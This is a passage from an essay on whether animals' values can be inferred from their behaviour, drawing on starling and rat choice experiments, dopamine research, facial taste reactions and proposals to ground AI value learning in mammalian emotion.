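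A bird that leaves a patch earlier or later than the marginal value theorem predicts may not be making a mistake. It may have seen a hawk, or the theorem may not describe its situation. *Balancing Energy Budget in a Central-Place Forager* points out that such models assume animals are well informed and travel takes little energy, and *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* adds that they usually assume there is another patch to find. Houston, Fayet and McNamara (2025), in *Optimal diving*, show that a diving animal's time under water depends on its oxygen as well as its prey. Even a perfect match with the prediction doesn't show that the animal compares rates. Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, list simpler rules, such as leaving after a fixed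 time. A bird that always leaves after 5 minutes will match the prediction if 5 minutes happens to be the best time, but it will stop matching if the distance between patches changes.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Psychologists have extended the assumption to cover limits on computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from a problem much like Armstrong and Mindermann's, that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behavior. They narrow the choice by assuming that a mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power, an idea called resource rationality. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) puts this into a formula. Among the rules of thumb that a given brain can carry out, the best one for a given environment maximizes

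expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and resources used

The rat at the fork looks only three steps ahead and would gain 1.07 pellets by looking one step further. If the effort of the extra planning outweighs that gain, the rat is already doing the best it can. A helper who leads it to the better arm still benefits it, because the rat gets the extra pellets without having to do the extra planning.

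How much we can learn from the formula depends on how well we know the costs. If we can choose them after seeing the behavior, we can make any rule come out best by assigning high enough costs to the alternatives. We also have to supply the utilities. Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Rational inattention in mice*, trained seven mice to turn a wheel toward the more vertical of two striped patterns for a milkshake, and varied which angles earned the most. They found that the mice distributed their limited visual precision so as to maximize the milkshake they got. But they assumed throughout that "the goal of the organism is to maximize reward consumption". We can therefore learn from the experiment about the planner of a mouse that wants milkshake, but not what else the mouse might want.

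### Starlings that give up food for news

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between two lit keys. When a bird pecked the informative key, the key changed color. One time in five it turned a color that meant food, and the bird got two pellets ten seconds later. Otherwise it turned a color that meant no food, and the bird waited ten seconds and got none. The uninformative key also turned one of two colors when pecked, but the bird had an even chance of getting the pellets after either color. A 25-second pause separated the trials. The bird could not use the information it got from the colors.

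The uninformative key gave two and a half times as much food. Yet over the last three of ten sessions, six birds chose the informative key 99.9 percent of the time, giving up 60 percent of the food they could have had. They kept this preference when the researchers lowered the informative key's chance of food to 15 percent and then to 10 percent, at which point they were losing 80 percent of the food. At 5 percent the birds varied more and chose it about 75 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They preferred the uninformative key only when the informative key never gave food.

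Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether the birds had misunderstood the odds by letting them choose directly between the colors that normally appeared after a peck. The birds chose the color for certain food over the two even-chance colors 89 and 83 percent of the time, and chose the color for no food over them only 4 and 6 percent of the time. They clearly knew what each color meant, but this doesn't quite show that they knew how often each one appeared. A bird that overestimated how often the certain-food color appeared would also favor the informative key.

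A second experiment makes that unlikely. One group of birds got the news only at the end of the ten seconds, with the same odds as before, and almost never chose the informative key. A mistaken belief about the odds should have misled these birds too. For another group, the researchers removed the color for food and kept the color for no food. These birds preferred the uninformative key at first, but eventually chose the informative one 97.7 percent of the time.

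### Lost time or welcome news

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the result by comparing the birds to predators. A predator that knows its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for something else. Let s be the time it takes to find prey, t the length of a chase and p the chance of success. Leaving out the time needed to eat the prey, a predator that finishes every chase gains

p / (s + t)

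while one that learns the outcome immediately, and gives up when the news is bad, gains

p / (s + pt)

They argue that the birds also ignore s, because it is the same for both options and cancels out in the comparison. The informative key then seems to give p meals for an average wait of pt, or one meal per ten seconds, whatever p is. The uninformative key seems to give half a meal per ten seconds. On this account, the birds want food but leave out two stretches of time when planning, one of which wild birds would rarely have to endure.

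Leaving out the search time, s, matters more than the comparison with a chase suggests. With s set to the experiment's 25-second pause, birds that could escape the useless waits would get 0.2/27, or 0.007, meals per second from the informative key and 0.5/35, or 0.014, from the uninformative one. The informative key would yield more only if the next opportunity came within about 3.3 seconds. So being able to use the news isn't enough to make the birds' preference optimal in the wild. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that wild animals usually meet prey one at a time, so their ways of choosing may not suit two options side by side. That may explain the mistake, but it also means that the birds would make it in some natural settings.

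The rival explanation is that the birds value the news itself. This explains their choices when the informative key gave food 10 percent of the time only if news was worth more than 0.4 of a meal per choice. If news was worth 0.5, the informative key would be worth 0.55 when it gave food 5 percent of the time, barely more than the other key's 0.5, and the birds' preference did weaken at that point. The ecological formula predicts no weakening there. But six birds at one setting are weak evidence, and we chose the value of 0.5 for news after seeing the results.

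Suppose a keeper disconnects the informative key, which gives food 20 percent of the time, and leaves the birds with a key that gives food 50 percent of the time. If the birds want only food and miscount time, they now get 0.3 of a meal more per choice. If news is worth half a meal to them, they lose the equivalent of 0.2 of a meal per choice.

Alternatively, birds could value only good news, because they have learned to associate its color with food. This is harder to believe because, when the informative key gave food 10 percent of the time, the good color appeared once in ten choices, so each appearance would have to be worth more than four meals on top of the meal it signaled. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on 24 rats, using two levers that gave food equally often. Rats preferred the informative lever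 99.8 percent of the time when sounds signaled both outcomes, 98.8 percent when a sound signaled only food, and 90 percent when a sound signaled only its absence. They therefore preferred the informative lever even when no sound signaled food, although they learned more slowly. The researchers conclude that neither explanation, in its original form, accounts for everything.

In *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards*, Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos (2024) tried to distinguish the ecological explanation from a liking for information. Seven pigeons chose between two keys that always led to food, after either a short or a long wait. The average wait was always 12.5 seconds, but only one key's colors showed which wait was coming. The pigeons had no preference when the two waits were equal. They chose the informative key 74 percent of the time when the waits were 10 and 15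 seconds, and 88 percent when they were 5 and 20. The researchers argue that pigeons that valued information for itself would have found the key equally attractive in both cases, whereas a wild bird gains more from avoiding a long wait when the short one is much shorter.

This rules out a bird that values all news equally. But a bird that dislikes uncertainty more when more is at stake would behave just as the pigeons did. The ecological explanation may account for why starlings choose as they do, but it doesn't show whether the cause lies in the planner or the reward function, so we still don't know what they value. Natural selection could have produced birds that ignore useless waits or birds that enjoy finding out, since either would usually have helped them find food. Ajuwon and colleagues allow for the second possibility when they suggest that evolution may build "utility functions that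 are somehow tricked" by laboratory tasks.

### What the assumption adds

Evolution is still worth considering because we can gather evidence about it without relying on the choices we are trying to interpret. It gives us a starting point even for species that nobody has tested. It also lets us compare food and danger in a common unit. Suppose that three pellets raise a wild rat's chance of surviving the week by 1 in 1,000, and that crossing open ground to reach them lowers it by 2 in 1,000. A rat that stays in the dark is then choosing well, but a hungrier rat, whose survival depends more on the pellets, should be more willing to cross. Biologists could measure both effects on survival without watching any rat choose at the fork.

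The assumption also makes predictions that could prove false, so it can't explain just any result. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that late news would reverse the starlings' preference, and it did. However, a dislike of long uncertainty predicts the same reversal.

But selection acts on what animals do, so it can't distinguish planner-reward pairs that produce the same behavior. A negated rat, which hates food and seeks it anyway, leaves as many descendants as an ordinary one, and so does an animal with the right reflexes and no values. To exclude these, we have to assume that evolution works by making animals value what helps them reproduce and pursue what they value. That is very plausible, but it is the same normative assumption we needed before we brought in evolution. Fitness can help us choose between food and darkness as the rat's goal only after we have made that assumption.

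### Values that differ from fitness

Armstrong and Mindermann consider resource rationality as a way around their theorem. They accept that it could in theory explain many human biases as the best use of limited computation in an ancestral environment, and so tell us something about how people plan. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". People who use contraception are one example.

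The objection also applies to animals, even though they don't use contraception. The farmed mink pushed heavy doors to reach a pool where they got no food or mates. A defender of the evolutionary assumption can reply that animals needn't value fitness itself, only things that used to go with it, such as swimming where there might be prey. I think this reply succeeds, but it weakens the assumption. We can list things that an animal probably values, but we don't know how much it values each one now that they no longer go together. We also don't know whether increasing an animal's fitness would benefit the animal.

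The weaker assumption also changes how to interpret a mismatch between the environment where a species evolved and the one it lives in. Pigeons do badly in many laboratory tasks. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* describes experiments in which they chose the later reward only 3 percent of the time, even though it was three times as large. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, their choices roughly followed the average payoff when no signals announced the outcome, but with signals they earned only a little over half as much food. These results are evidence against using present energy gain as the reward function, but not against the claim that pigeons chose well in the environment where they evolved. In an unfamiliar environment, an animal that plans well may still fail, and the desires it evolved with may no longer benefit it.

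### Choosing the right past

Nobody can observe the ancestral environment, so researchers may imagine one that fits the behavior they found. Ajuwon and colleagues acknowledge that the ecological explanation for valuing useless information comes after the fact. In a later study, *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave eight goldfish over 500 choices each between an informative and an uninformative option that gave food equally often. The fish swam away when a signal meant no food, so they had learned what it meant, but they showed no preference for the informative option. The researchers suggest that goldfish may not need this information, because carp mostly suck up food or scavenge instead of chasing prey. They add that only field research could establish this. Until someone does that research, researchers can use evolution to explain both the starlings'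 preference and the goldfish's lack of one.

The best way to test an evolutionary explanation is to build the natural situation it supposes and see what the animals do. *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* (González-Barriga and Orduña, 2024) reports such a test with six rats in a maze of doors and tunnels. One door led to food 20 percent of the time, and the tunnel that opened behind it showed whether food was coming. The other door led to food half the time, with no such clue. The rats chose the informative door only about 6 percent of the time. The researchers then opened an escape route. The rats soon left the foodless tunnel in more than 84 percent of trials and never left the other tunnels, as a sensible predator would. But they didn't choose the informative door more often.

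This supports the assumption that animals abandon a hopeless pursuit, at least for rats, but not the idea that they generally ignore search time when they choose. The rats had good reason to keep choosing the richer door. Running through a tunnel usually took less than 2 seconds, so by the formula above, the informative door would have been better only if a rat could start again within about 0.7 seconds. González-Barriga and Orduña also suggest that escaping may have saved too little, and longer tunnels with a quicker way back would be a fairer test. They report an earlier experiment in which pigeons could use a key to end the wait. The pigeons used it only 26 percent of the time when the next trial was 10 seconds away, and 80 percent when it was 1 second away. Because they often sat through a useless wait they could have ended, they don't closely match the predator in the formula.

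Domestic animals evolved in the wild and then under human breeding, so a guess about what they want could draw on either period. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues note that breeding and rearing in captivity may have changed the behavior of goldfish and of laboratory rats and mice, whereas the starlings came from the wild. On farms, people decide which animals reproduce. If a farmer breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs, a hen gets descendants by laying eggs, but it would be absurd to conclude that she wants each egg more than anything else. The farmer may have selected for a body that lays many eggs without changing what the hen values, or may have changed her fears and appetites as a side effect.

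We could use the wild ancestor instead, since a relatively short period of breeding is unlikely to have removed hunger or fear. The mink give this some support, because they still worked to reach the pool despite coming from farm stock. But knowledge of wild mink only suggested that a pool was worth offering, and it would have suggested the same for a breed that had lost the desire for one. The weighted doors were needed to show that these mink would work for a pool.

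## Evidence from brains and bodies

Two animals that behave identically in every situation may still have different brains, so examining their brains might reveal a difference that no behavioral test could. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and explore it in an appendix with a game of poker.

Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table give her a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold beats hers, but he has been playing very confidently, as if he had it. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards, instead of folding and giving up the hand. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

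Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each Alice. The program for the Alice who plays for money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The program for the Alice who plays for love estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behavior and calls if that chance is below one half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants the money.

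This works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean, and neurons don't have names. If we rename a variable in the money program from "chance of winning" to "chance of losing", the computer runs exactly as before, but the program now seems to describe an Alice who wants to lose and badly misjudges her cards. Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this as the old problem of symbol grounding, the question of what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for.

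We could find out what Alice's variable represents by dealing thousands of hands and checking whether its value rises with her real chance of winning. Neuroscientists label neurons in a similar way. If a cell fires whenever a rat is in one corner of a box, it probably represents that corner. But this method requires comparing the neuron's activity with something outside the brain, and we have no independent measure of how much a rat likes something.

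In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes looking for the labels of "better" and "worse" that people attach to possibilities in their mental models. A commenter replied that we would still need to decide which labels count. For example, someone who imagines what a friend wants has a model of the friend's likes and dislikes in their own brain, and it is unclear whether a reflex expresses a value. Armstrong agrees that treating these labels as preferences is a normative assumption. He thinks neuroscience can help find them. For an animal, we would also have to decide what such a label looks like.

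### Dopamine and the inferred rewards of mice

Dopamine, a chemical messenger, is the best-known candidate for a reward signal in the brain. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) measured it in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps to put movements in sequence, while mice explored an empty arena in the dark. Software divided the behavior into 37 common movements, such as rearing and grooming, which typically lasted about 0.4 seconds. Nearly every movement came with a burst of dopamine. When the burst was large, the mouse used that movement more over the next several minutes.

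*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies IRL to 159 sequences from this dataset. It treats the mouse's current movement as the state and the next movement as the action, with ten of each. Dopamine varies even when a mouse makes the same transition, so the method estimates a range of rewards for each transition instead of a single number. The average inferred reward correlated with the average dopamine signal at about 0.3.

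A correlation of 0.3 means that the inferred rewards account for about 9 percent of the variation in dopamine. This suggests that rewards inferred from behavior have some connection to brain activity. But the researchers chose a skewed distribution for the rewards because earlier work had found that dopamine signals were skewed, and that choice partly explains why the two distributions have similar shapes. The skewed distribution also produced the highest correlation between the averages.

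The correlation also depends on which reward function the method selects. Under softmax choice, we could add a state-dependent shift to the rewards, with a free number for each of the ten movements, without changing the model mouse's behavior. The shifted rewards would correlate differently with dopamine. The paper claims only to recover a reward function that fits under its assumptions, not a unique true one.

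The negated pair, in which the mouse dislikes everything the ordinary mouse likes, would have a correlation of −0.3. If we knew that dopamine was higher when a mouse got what it valued, this negative correlation would be evidence against the negated pair, and behavior can't provide such evidence.

### What dopamine measures

Neuroscientists have long thought that dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected. In the notation of reinforcement learning, the error is

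δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) is the value the animal expected from its current state, and V(s′) is the value it expects from the next one. Suppose a mouse has learned that a tone means a drop of water one step later, that the drop is worth 1, and that γ is 0.9. When the tone sounds unexpectedly, the error is 0.9. When the water arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, because the mouse was expecting it. Someone who read this signal as the reward itself would conclude that the mouse loves the tone and doesn't care about water.

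Prediction errors could also make IRL look more successful than it is. The formula for δ is the same as the one Rawat and Rust derived for the logarithm of the policy, except in how V is calculated. If dopamine signals prediction errors, it should therefore be higher for transitions that a mouse makes more often, whatever the mouse values. A good control would be to correlate dopamine with the logarithm of each transition's frequency, which requires no model of planning. If that correlation was also about 0.3, the inferred rewards would predict dopamine no better than transition frequency does.

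Markowitz and colleagues showed that a simulated agent could learn to move much as the mice did if it treated the recorded dopamine as its reward. But they note that their data are also consistent with versions of the model in which dopamine is a prediction error. They considered whether the brain might mistake random changes in dopamine for rewards, so that a mouse reared more often only because of chemical noise. They think this is unlikely because the mice's behavior changed over time in a characteristic way.

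In another experiment, researchers used light to trigger dopamine release whenever a mouse made a chosen movement. Some of the mice made that movement more often, and kept doing so in later sessions without the light. This shows that dopamine can make a mouse repeat a movement, but not that the mouse enjoys the dopamine. A mouse loses something when the experimenter turns off the light if the dopamine is rewarding in itself, but may lose nothing if the dopamine only strengthens a habit.

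Long and Masmanidis (2025), in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, review another dispute, about whether these signals serve learning, movement or both. They argue that dopamine matters more for learning than for controlling movement from moment to moment. *Putting desire on a budget* describes evidence that dopamine also affects how hard an animal will work. Changing a rat's dopamine didn't alter which food it preferred when the food was free, but rats with more dopamine worked harder for a preferred food. Two mink that enjoy swimming equally might therefore push different weights to reach a pool if their dopamine systems differ.

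### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall believing this too, until experiments led by Berridge gave a different result. His method, the taste reactivity test, relies on the faces animals make. Human infants lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. Experimenters put a solution directly into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to approach it or decide to drink.

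Researchers used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two parts of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily again, or pursued any other reward. Yet when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats reacted just as normal rats do. If dopamine produced the pleasure of sweetness, they should have licked their lips less.

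These rats could also learn to dislike the sweet solution, and after that training they gaped and shook their heads when they tasted it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their positive reactions to another sweet taste. Their reactions therefore still depended on what they were tasting and what they had learned about it.

*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly toward sweet food and eat more of it, but manipulating dopamine doesn't reliably change their positive reactions to the taste. Robinson and Berridge therefore distinguish "wanting", the motivation to pursue a reward, from "liking", the reaction to getting it. In their view, dopamine is needed only for wanting.

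IRL would give the wrong answer for the rats without dopamine if liking is what matters to them. An observer who saw only their choices would conclude that food had no value to them, or too little to justify the effort of eating it. A helper who believed this would not bother giving them something sweet by tube, although their faces suggest that they would like it. We could treat liking as the reward and wanting as part of the planner, so that losing dopamine damages the planner. Or we could treat wanting as the reward, in which case these rats have stopped valuing food.

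People can show a similar split. Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Even if we could ask an animal what it wanted, its answer might not match what it worked for.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that splits between wanting and liking often result from artificial interference with dopamine, or from disorders such as addiction. Normally, wanting works by changing how rewarding something is, so a hungry animal both wants food more and likes it more. This is a good reason to trust the choices of a healthy mink more than those of a rat with almost no dopamine. But to apply this reasoning to a particular animal, we have to know that its dopamine system is working normally.

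Evidence also conflicts on whether dopamine affects liking. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get shorter when researchers dilute the sugar. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor also shorten the bursts, as if the rats enjoyed the sugar less. In reply, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out that a rat has to approach a spout and choose to drink from it, so licking also depends on wanting. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that a rat's facial reactions measure liking better than its licking does.

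### Whether a face fixes the sign

A rat's face might help us exclude the negated pair, because it seems to show whether the rat likes something even if we don't know how the rat plans. In an experiment described in *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, researchers put sugar solutions of three strengths into the mouths of 18 rats. Half the rats had damage to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. Stronger solutions caused more tongue protrusions (p < 0.01) and fewer aversive reactions, such as gaping and nose rubbing (p < 0.05). The rats with brain damage stuck out their tongues less at every strength (p < 0.05), but their aversive reactions were normal.

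We would expect the first result if tongue protrusions show liking. The second could mean that the damaged rats enjoyed sugar less, or that they enjoyed it as much as the others but had more trouble sticking out their tongues. Their normal aversive reactions make general weakness unlikely, but those reactions use different movements. So even facial reactions depend on something like a planner, which turns liking into movement and can go wrong.

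Facial reactions are also behavior. A policy includes everything an animal does, so if licking the lips counts as an action, the negated rat licks its lips at sugar even though it hates it. To reject this account, we have to assume that a rat's positive reactions mean what ours do. The main evidence is that related species react similarly to the same tastes, and that human adults say they enjoy sweet ones. This makes the assumption very reasonable, but an experiment on rats alone couldn't test it.

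*Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that sweet tastes produce these expressions even in decerebrate rats, whose forebrains have been disconnected, and in infants born without most of the forebrain. It cites this as strong evidence that brain areas outside the forebrain contribute to the experience of liking. But the expressions may be reflexes that can occur without liking.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) uses "liking" in quotation marks for a reaction that need not be conscious. He responds to Joseph LeDoux, who thinks we can't determine scientifically whether animals feel anything, and Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argues that a growling dog almost certainly isn't angry, because it lacks the necessary concepts. Berridge replies that we can't be certain what other people feel either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard.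 I think he is right, but his reply doesn't show that a particular facial reaction reflects something the animal values.

Brain recordings can at least help us sort outcomes into groups. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salty water normally made rats lick less and lowered the activity of their dopamine neurons below its usual level. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, the same water made them lick vigorously, and the neurons' activity peaked higher than it had for sugar. Salt had moved from the group of outcomes that rats avoid to the group that includes sugar.

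*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had learned to associate a bitter or sour flavor with salt. When they later ran short of sodium for the first time, they sought out that flavor. They had never tasted salt while short of sodium, so they couldn't have learned that it was now good. This suggests that the need for sodium changed the flavor's value directly.

If salt and sugar fall into the same group whether we measure dopamine neurons, licking or facial reactions, we only need to decide which group is good. Assuming that a healthy rat likes sugar, for example, fixes the sign for salt and for everything else in either group. Two sections ago, assuming that a mouse likes water also fixed the sign, but only for tasks in which the mouse used the same planner. A facial reaction doesn't depend on how far ahead the rat looks or how well it knows a maze, but we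 still have to assume that the reaction means the same thing for every taste.

Welfare scientists also study whether injured animals choose painkillers. If lame hens eat more feed containing a painkiller than healthy hens do, the obvious explanation is that their legs hurt and they want relief. This is good evidence that the drug affects lame hens differently from healthy ones. But it is still a choice test, and a lame hen that enjoyed pain and always picked what she liked least would also choose the painkiller.

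Tests of optimistic or pessimistic judgment have a similar problem. An animal learns that approaching after a high tone brings food and approaching after a low tone brings a puff of air. The experimenter then plays a tone in between and takes a willingness to approach as a sign of a good mood. If the puff is as bad as the food is good, the animal should approach when it expects a chance of food above one half. If the puff is twice as bad, the chance must be above two thirds. Suppose two animals both expect a 60 percent chance of food, but the puff is twice as bad for one of them. That animal would stay away and seem pessimistic, although it only dislikes the puff more. The test also assumes that food is good and the puff is bad.

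### Values that mammals share

Some researchers hope that shared biology can supply the assumptions that behavior can't. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They want AI systems to start with a rough model of mammalian values and refine it by observing people. A better starting point would let a system learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

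For the mammalian part, they use neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and co-author Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Each involves particular brain regions or chemicals, mostly in the older parts of the brain below the cortex. Fear, for example, involves parts of the amygdala and the hypothalamus, and care involves the hormone oxytocin.

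Sarma and Hay are interested in human values, but their proposal may work better for other mammals, because we could leave out human culture. An observer of the rat at the fork would have a reason to include fear in the reward function before seeing the rat avoid the light, and so would be less likely to mistake a frightened rat for an impatient one. But the list of seven systems doesn't specify how much a rat's fear is worth in pellets. Darkness had to be worth about 1.2 pellets for a patient rat to go left, and a rat with all seven systems might value it at half or twice that.

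The list also leaves unclear whether some systems produce positive or negative emotions. Sarma and Hay describe fear as a state that an animal would prefer not to be in, which excludes a rat that enjoys being afraid. But they say seeking can produce both positive and negative emotions, and rage, though usually unpleasant, can come with a feeling of triumph. If a mouse attacks an intruder, we can't tell from the name of the system whether the fight was good for the mouse.

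Sarma and Hay suggest that researchers could eventually test the idea by applying IRL to large collections of videos and comparing the goals it infers for humans, other mammals and animals that aren't mammals. This would run into the original problem. If the method assumed that a cat and a person planned equally far ahead, some of the difference between their inferred values would actually come from a difference in foresight. The test would work only if we already had a good model of how each species plans.

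*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses a related plan to infer the human brain's reward functions and put the desirable ones into AI systems, leaving out those that lead to aggression or the pursuit of power. An engineer can choose to leave out aggression, but someone trying to find out what a mouse values has to decide whether its aggression is one of its values, and knowing which brain region produces the aggression isn't enough to decide that.

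It is also unclear how far the list extends beyond mammals. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), a later version of the proposal, mentions other vertebrates and animals, but the systems it lists are still those shared by all mammals. Birds and fish have some of the same brain structures, so parts of the list may apply to starlings and goldfish. An octopus's brain evolved separately from ours, so we would need other evidence that it has anything like care or play. The taste reactivity test has a similar limit because it uses reactions such as lip licking, and starlings have no lips.

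### From feelings to worms

In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) start from taxis, which is movement toward or away from something, such as a worm crawling toward food, and is much older than mammals. They propose that good and bad feelings evolved to link an animal's movements to the condition of its body, and that brains later used the same machinery to steer through internal states such as hunger. They suggest that grounding values in the body in this way could help overcome results like Armstrong and Mindermann's.

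Their model makes reward depend on how fast things are improving. If c is the concentration of something attractive where the animal is, the reward at each moment is

r = d/dt (log c)

A worm that crawls from a concentration of 10 to 11 gets a total reward of log 1.1, or about 0.095, and so does one that crawls from 100 to 110. A worm that is already at the best spot and stays there gets no reward. This reward may be a good description of the signal that steers a worm, but to measure how well off the worm is, a helper would also need log c, where c is the concentration at the worm's location.

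Sennesh and Ramstead chose the roundworm *C. elegans* because, they say, it can't learn to associate events across time. Its movements should therefore depend on what it senses now, and we wouldn't have to infer its beliefs about the future. But Yamaguchi and colleagues found that worms moved toward or away from 20°C depending on whether they had been fed or starved at that temperature. A worm's past therefore affects what attracts it, even if it makes no predictions. The worms without AFD cells also showed that a change in what a worm can sense may look like a change in what it values.

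The model also assumes a sign, namely that a higher c is better for the worm. A substance counts as attractive because worms approach it, but we could also describe the same worm as heading for the lowest value of −log c, which Sennesh and Ramstead call energy. To justify the sign, we need a link to the worm's body, such as nerve cells that respond to a lack of food. We then have to assume that an animal values whatever keeps its body in good condition. That is plausible for a hungry worm, but it doesn't obviously explain why starlings give up food for information they can't use.

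This proposal covers many more animals than Sarma and Hay's, because insects, fish and octopuses all move toward some things and away from others. But so do bacteria, and few people would conclude that bacteria have values. The proposal is also hardest to apply to the animals whose values interest us most. Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that a mouse's behavior reflects what it has learned to expect as well as what it senses now. To separate the two, experimenters would have to switch off everything the mouse had learned and stop it from learning more.

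The same chemical can have different effects in different animals. When Markowitz and colleagues stimulated dopamine release in mice for several seconds, the mice sped up. Sennesh and Ramstead report that activating the dopamine neurons of *C. elegans* makes the worm slow down, as if it had found a patch of food. A researcher who used the mouse's response to interpret the worm's could easily mistake this slowing for a loss of interest.

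## Assumptions that only human judgment can supply

Choice tests, evolutionary arguments and brain recordings all depend on the assumption that animals tend to approach what is good for them, which none of these methods can test. Without it, we could explain a mouse's drinking equally well by saying that it is thirsty or that it hates water and always does what it likes least. Almost everyone accepts the assumption, though it can't be learned just by observing mice.

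People make similar assumptions about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong gives anger and drunkenness as examples. People usually agree about who is angry, and they usually agree that being drunk makes people reason badly.

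Alice might call Bob's bet at poker either to win money or to flatter him. We could find out which by watching how she reacts when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But this works only because we already assume a lot about how people flirt and confide. An Alice who wants money could, in theory, behave in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants Bob. We ignore this possibility because it doesn't fit the model of human beings that most of us share. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers could find out which assumptions people share and build those into their methods.

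A commenter objected that people's assumptions are just as hard to identify as their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but he didn't think either task was hopeless.

With people, we can also ask what they value. Their answers aren't fully reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of survey questions changes how people describe their own values. But people can at least tell us when we have misunderstood them.

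### Reading a cow, a frog or a bee

Seth Baum, who writes about the ethics of AI, says that designers of AI systems have no access to a cow's or a frog's experience, so inferring its values from any kind of measurement takes "sweeping assumptions" (quoted in Ziesche, *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*). Agreement between observers is weaker evidence about animals than about people, since two farmers may agree that a cow is content only because both are human.

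In *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, Armstrong shows how an observer could stay wrong indefinitely. He imagines an alien whose own species is sincere when it speaks emotionally and in public. She assumes that humans are the same, and that what they say calmly in private doesn't count. The evidence seems to support her, because people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but their obedience matches the praise. If someone calmly explains her mistake, she ignores the explanation because it is calm. She politely agrees anyway, since she thinks calm agreement means nothing, and it may be a long time before anyone notices that she hasn't changed her mind.

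A farmer could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose he assumes that quiet cows are contented, but his cows go quiet when they are in pain. He will take cows in pain to be contented, and he can put the occasional struggle down to bad temper. The cows don't know about his mistake and can't correct it.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that we can predict mammals well enough to design better traps by working out what they know, prefer and want to avoid. But a successful trap shows only that the trapper knew where the mouse would go, and even experts often misjudge how animals solve a task, as Genzel warned. Dennett also recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. This description was useful for working out how to protect a water pump, although lightning doesn't want anything. So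 being able to describe a bee easily as wanting nectar is not much evidence that it does.

To measure how accurately people read animals, researchers have to compare their judgments with something other than more human judgments. For example, they could ask observers to rate the pain of injured and healthy cows without knowing which were which, then check whether the ratings of the injured cows fell after a painkiller. A good result would show that people recognize what an injury does to a cow's face and posture, but we would still be assuming that the cow minds the injury. Ziesche reports that facial expressions help researchers assess pain in some animals, but a frog's face moves little and a bee's face hardly moves at all.

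Commenters on Armstrong's story raised the same difficulty with other species. One thought that ants like sugar, but wouldn't be shocked if a spill on the counter didn't attract every ant within ten miles, because most wouldn't know about it. Armstrong replied that the number of assumptions grows quickly. The observer has to distinguish ants that don't know about the sugar from ants that don't care, and both from ants that can't plan the whole journey. Another commenter mentioned humpback whales, whose songs can go on for days and are still a mystery after decades of study.

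### Whether there is a true reward

Whether these assumptions can be false depends on what it means to value something. Dennett contrasts two views about beliefs, and his argument also covers desires. A realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is a fact about what is inside someone and observers can only make good or bad guesses about it. An interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on what the observer is interested in. Dennett says that no serious theorist holds either view in this simple form, and his own position combines them.

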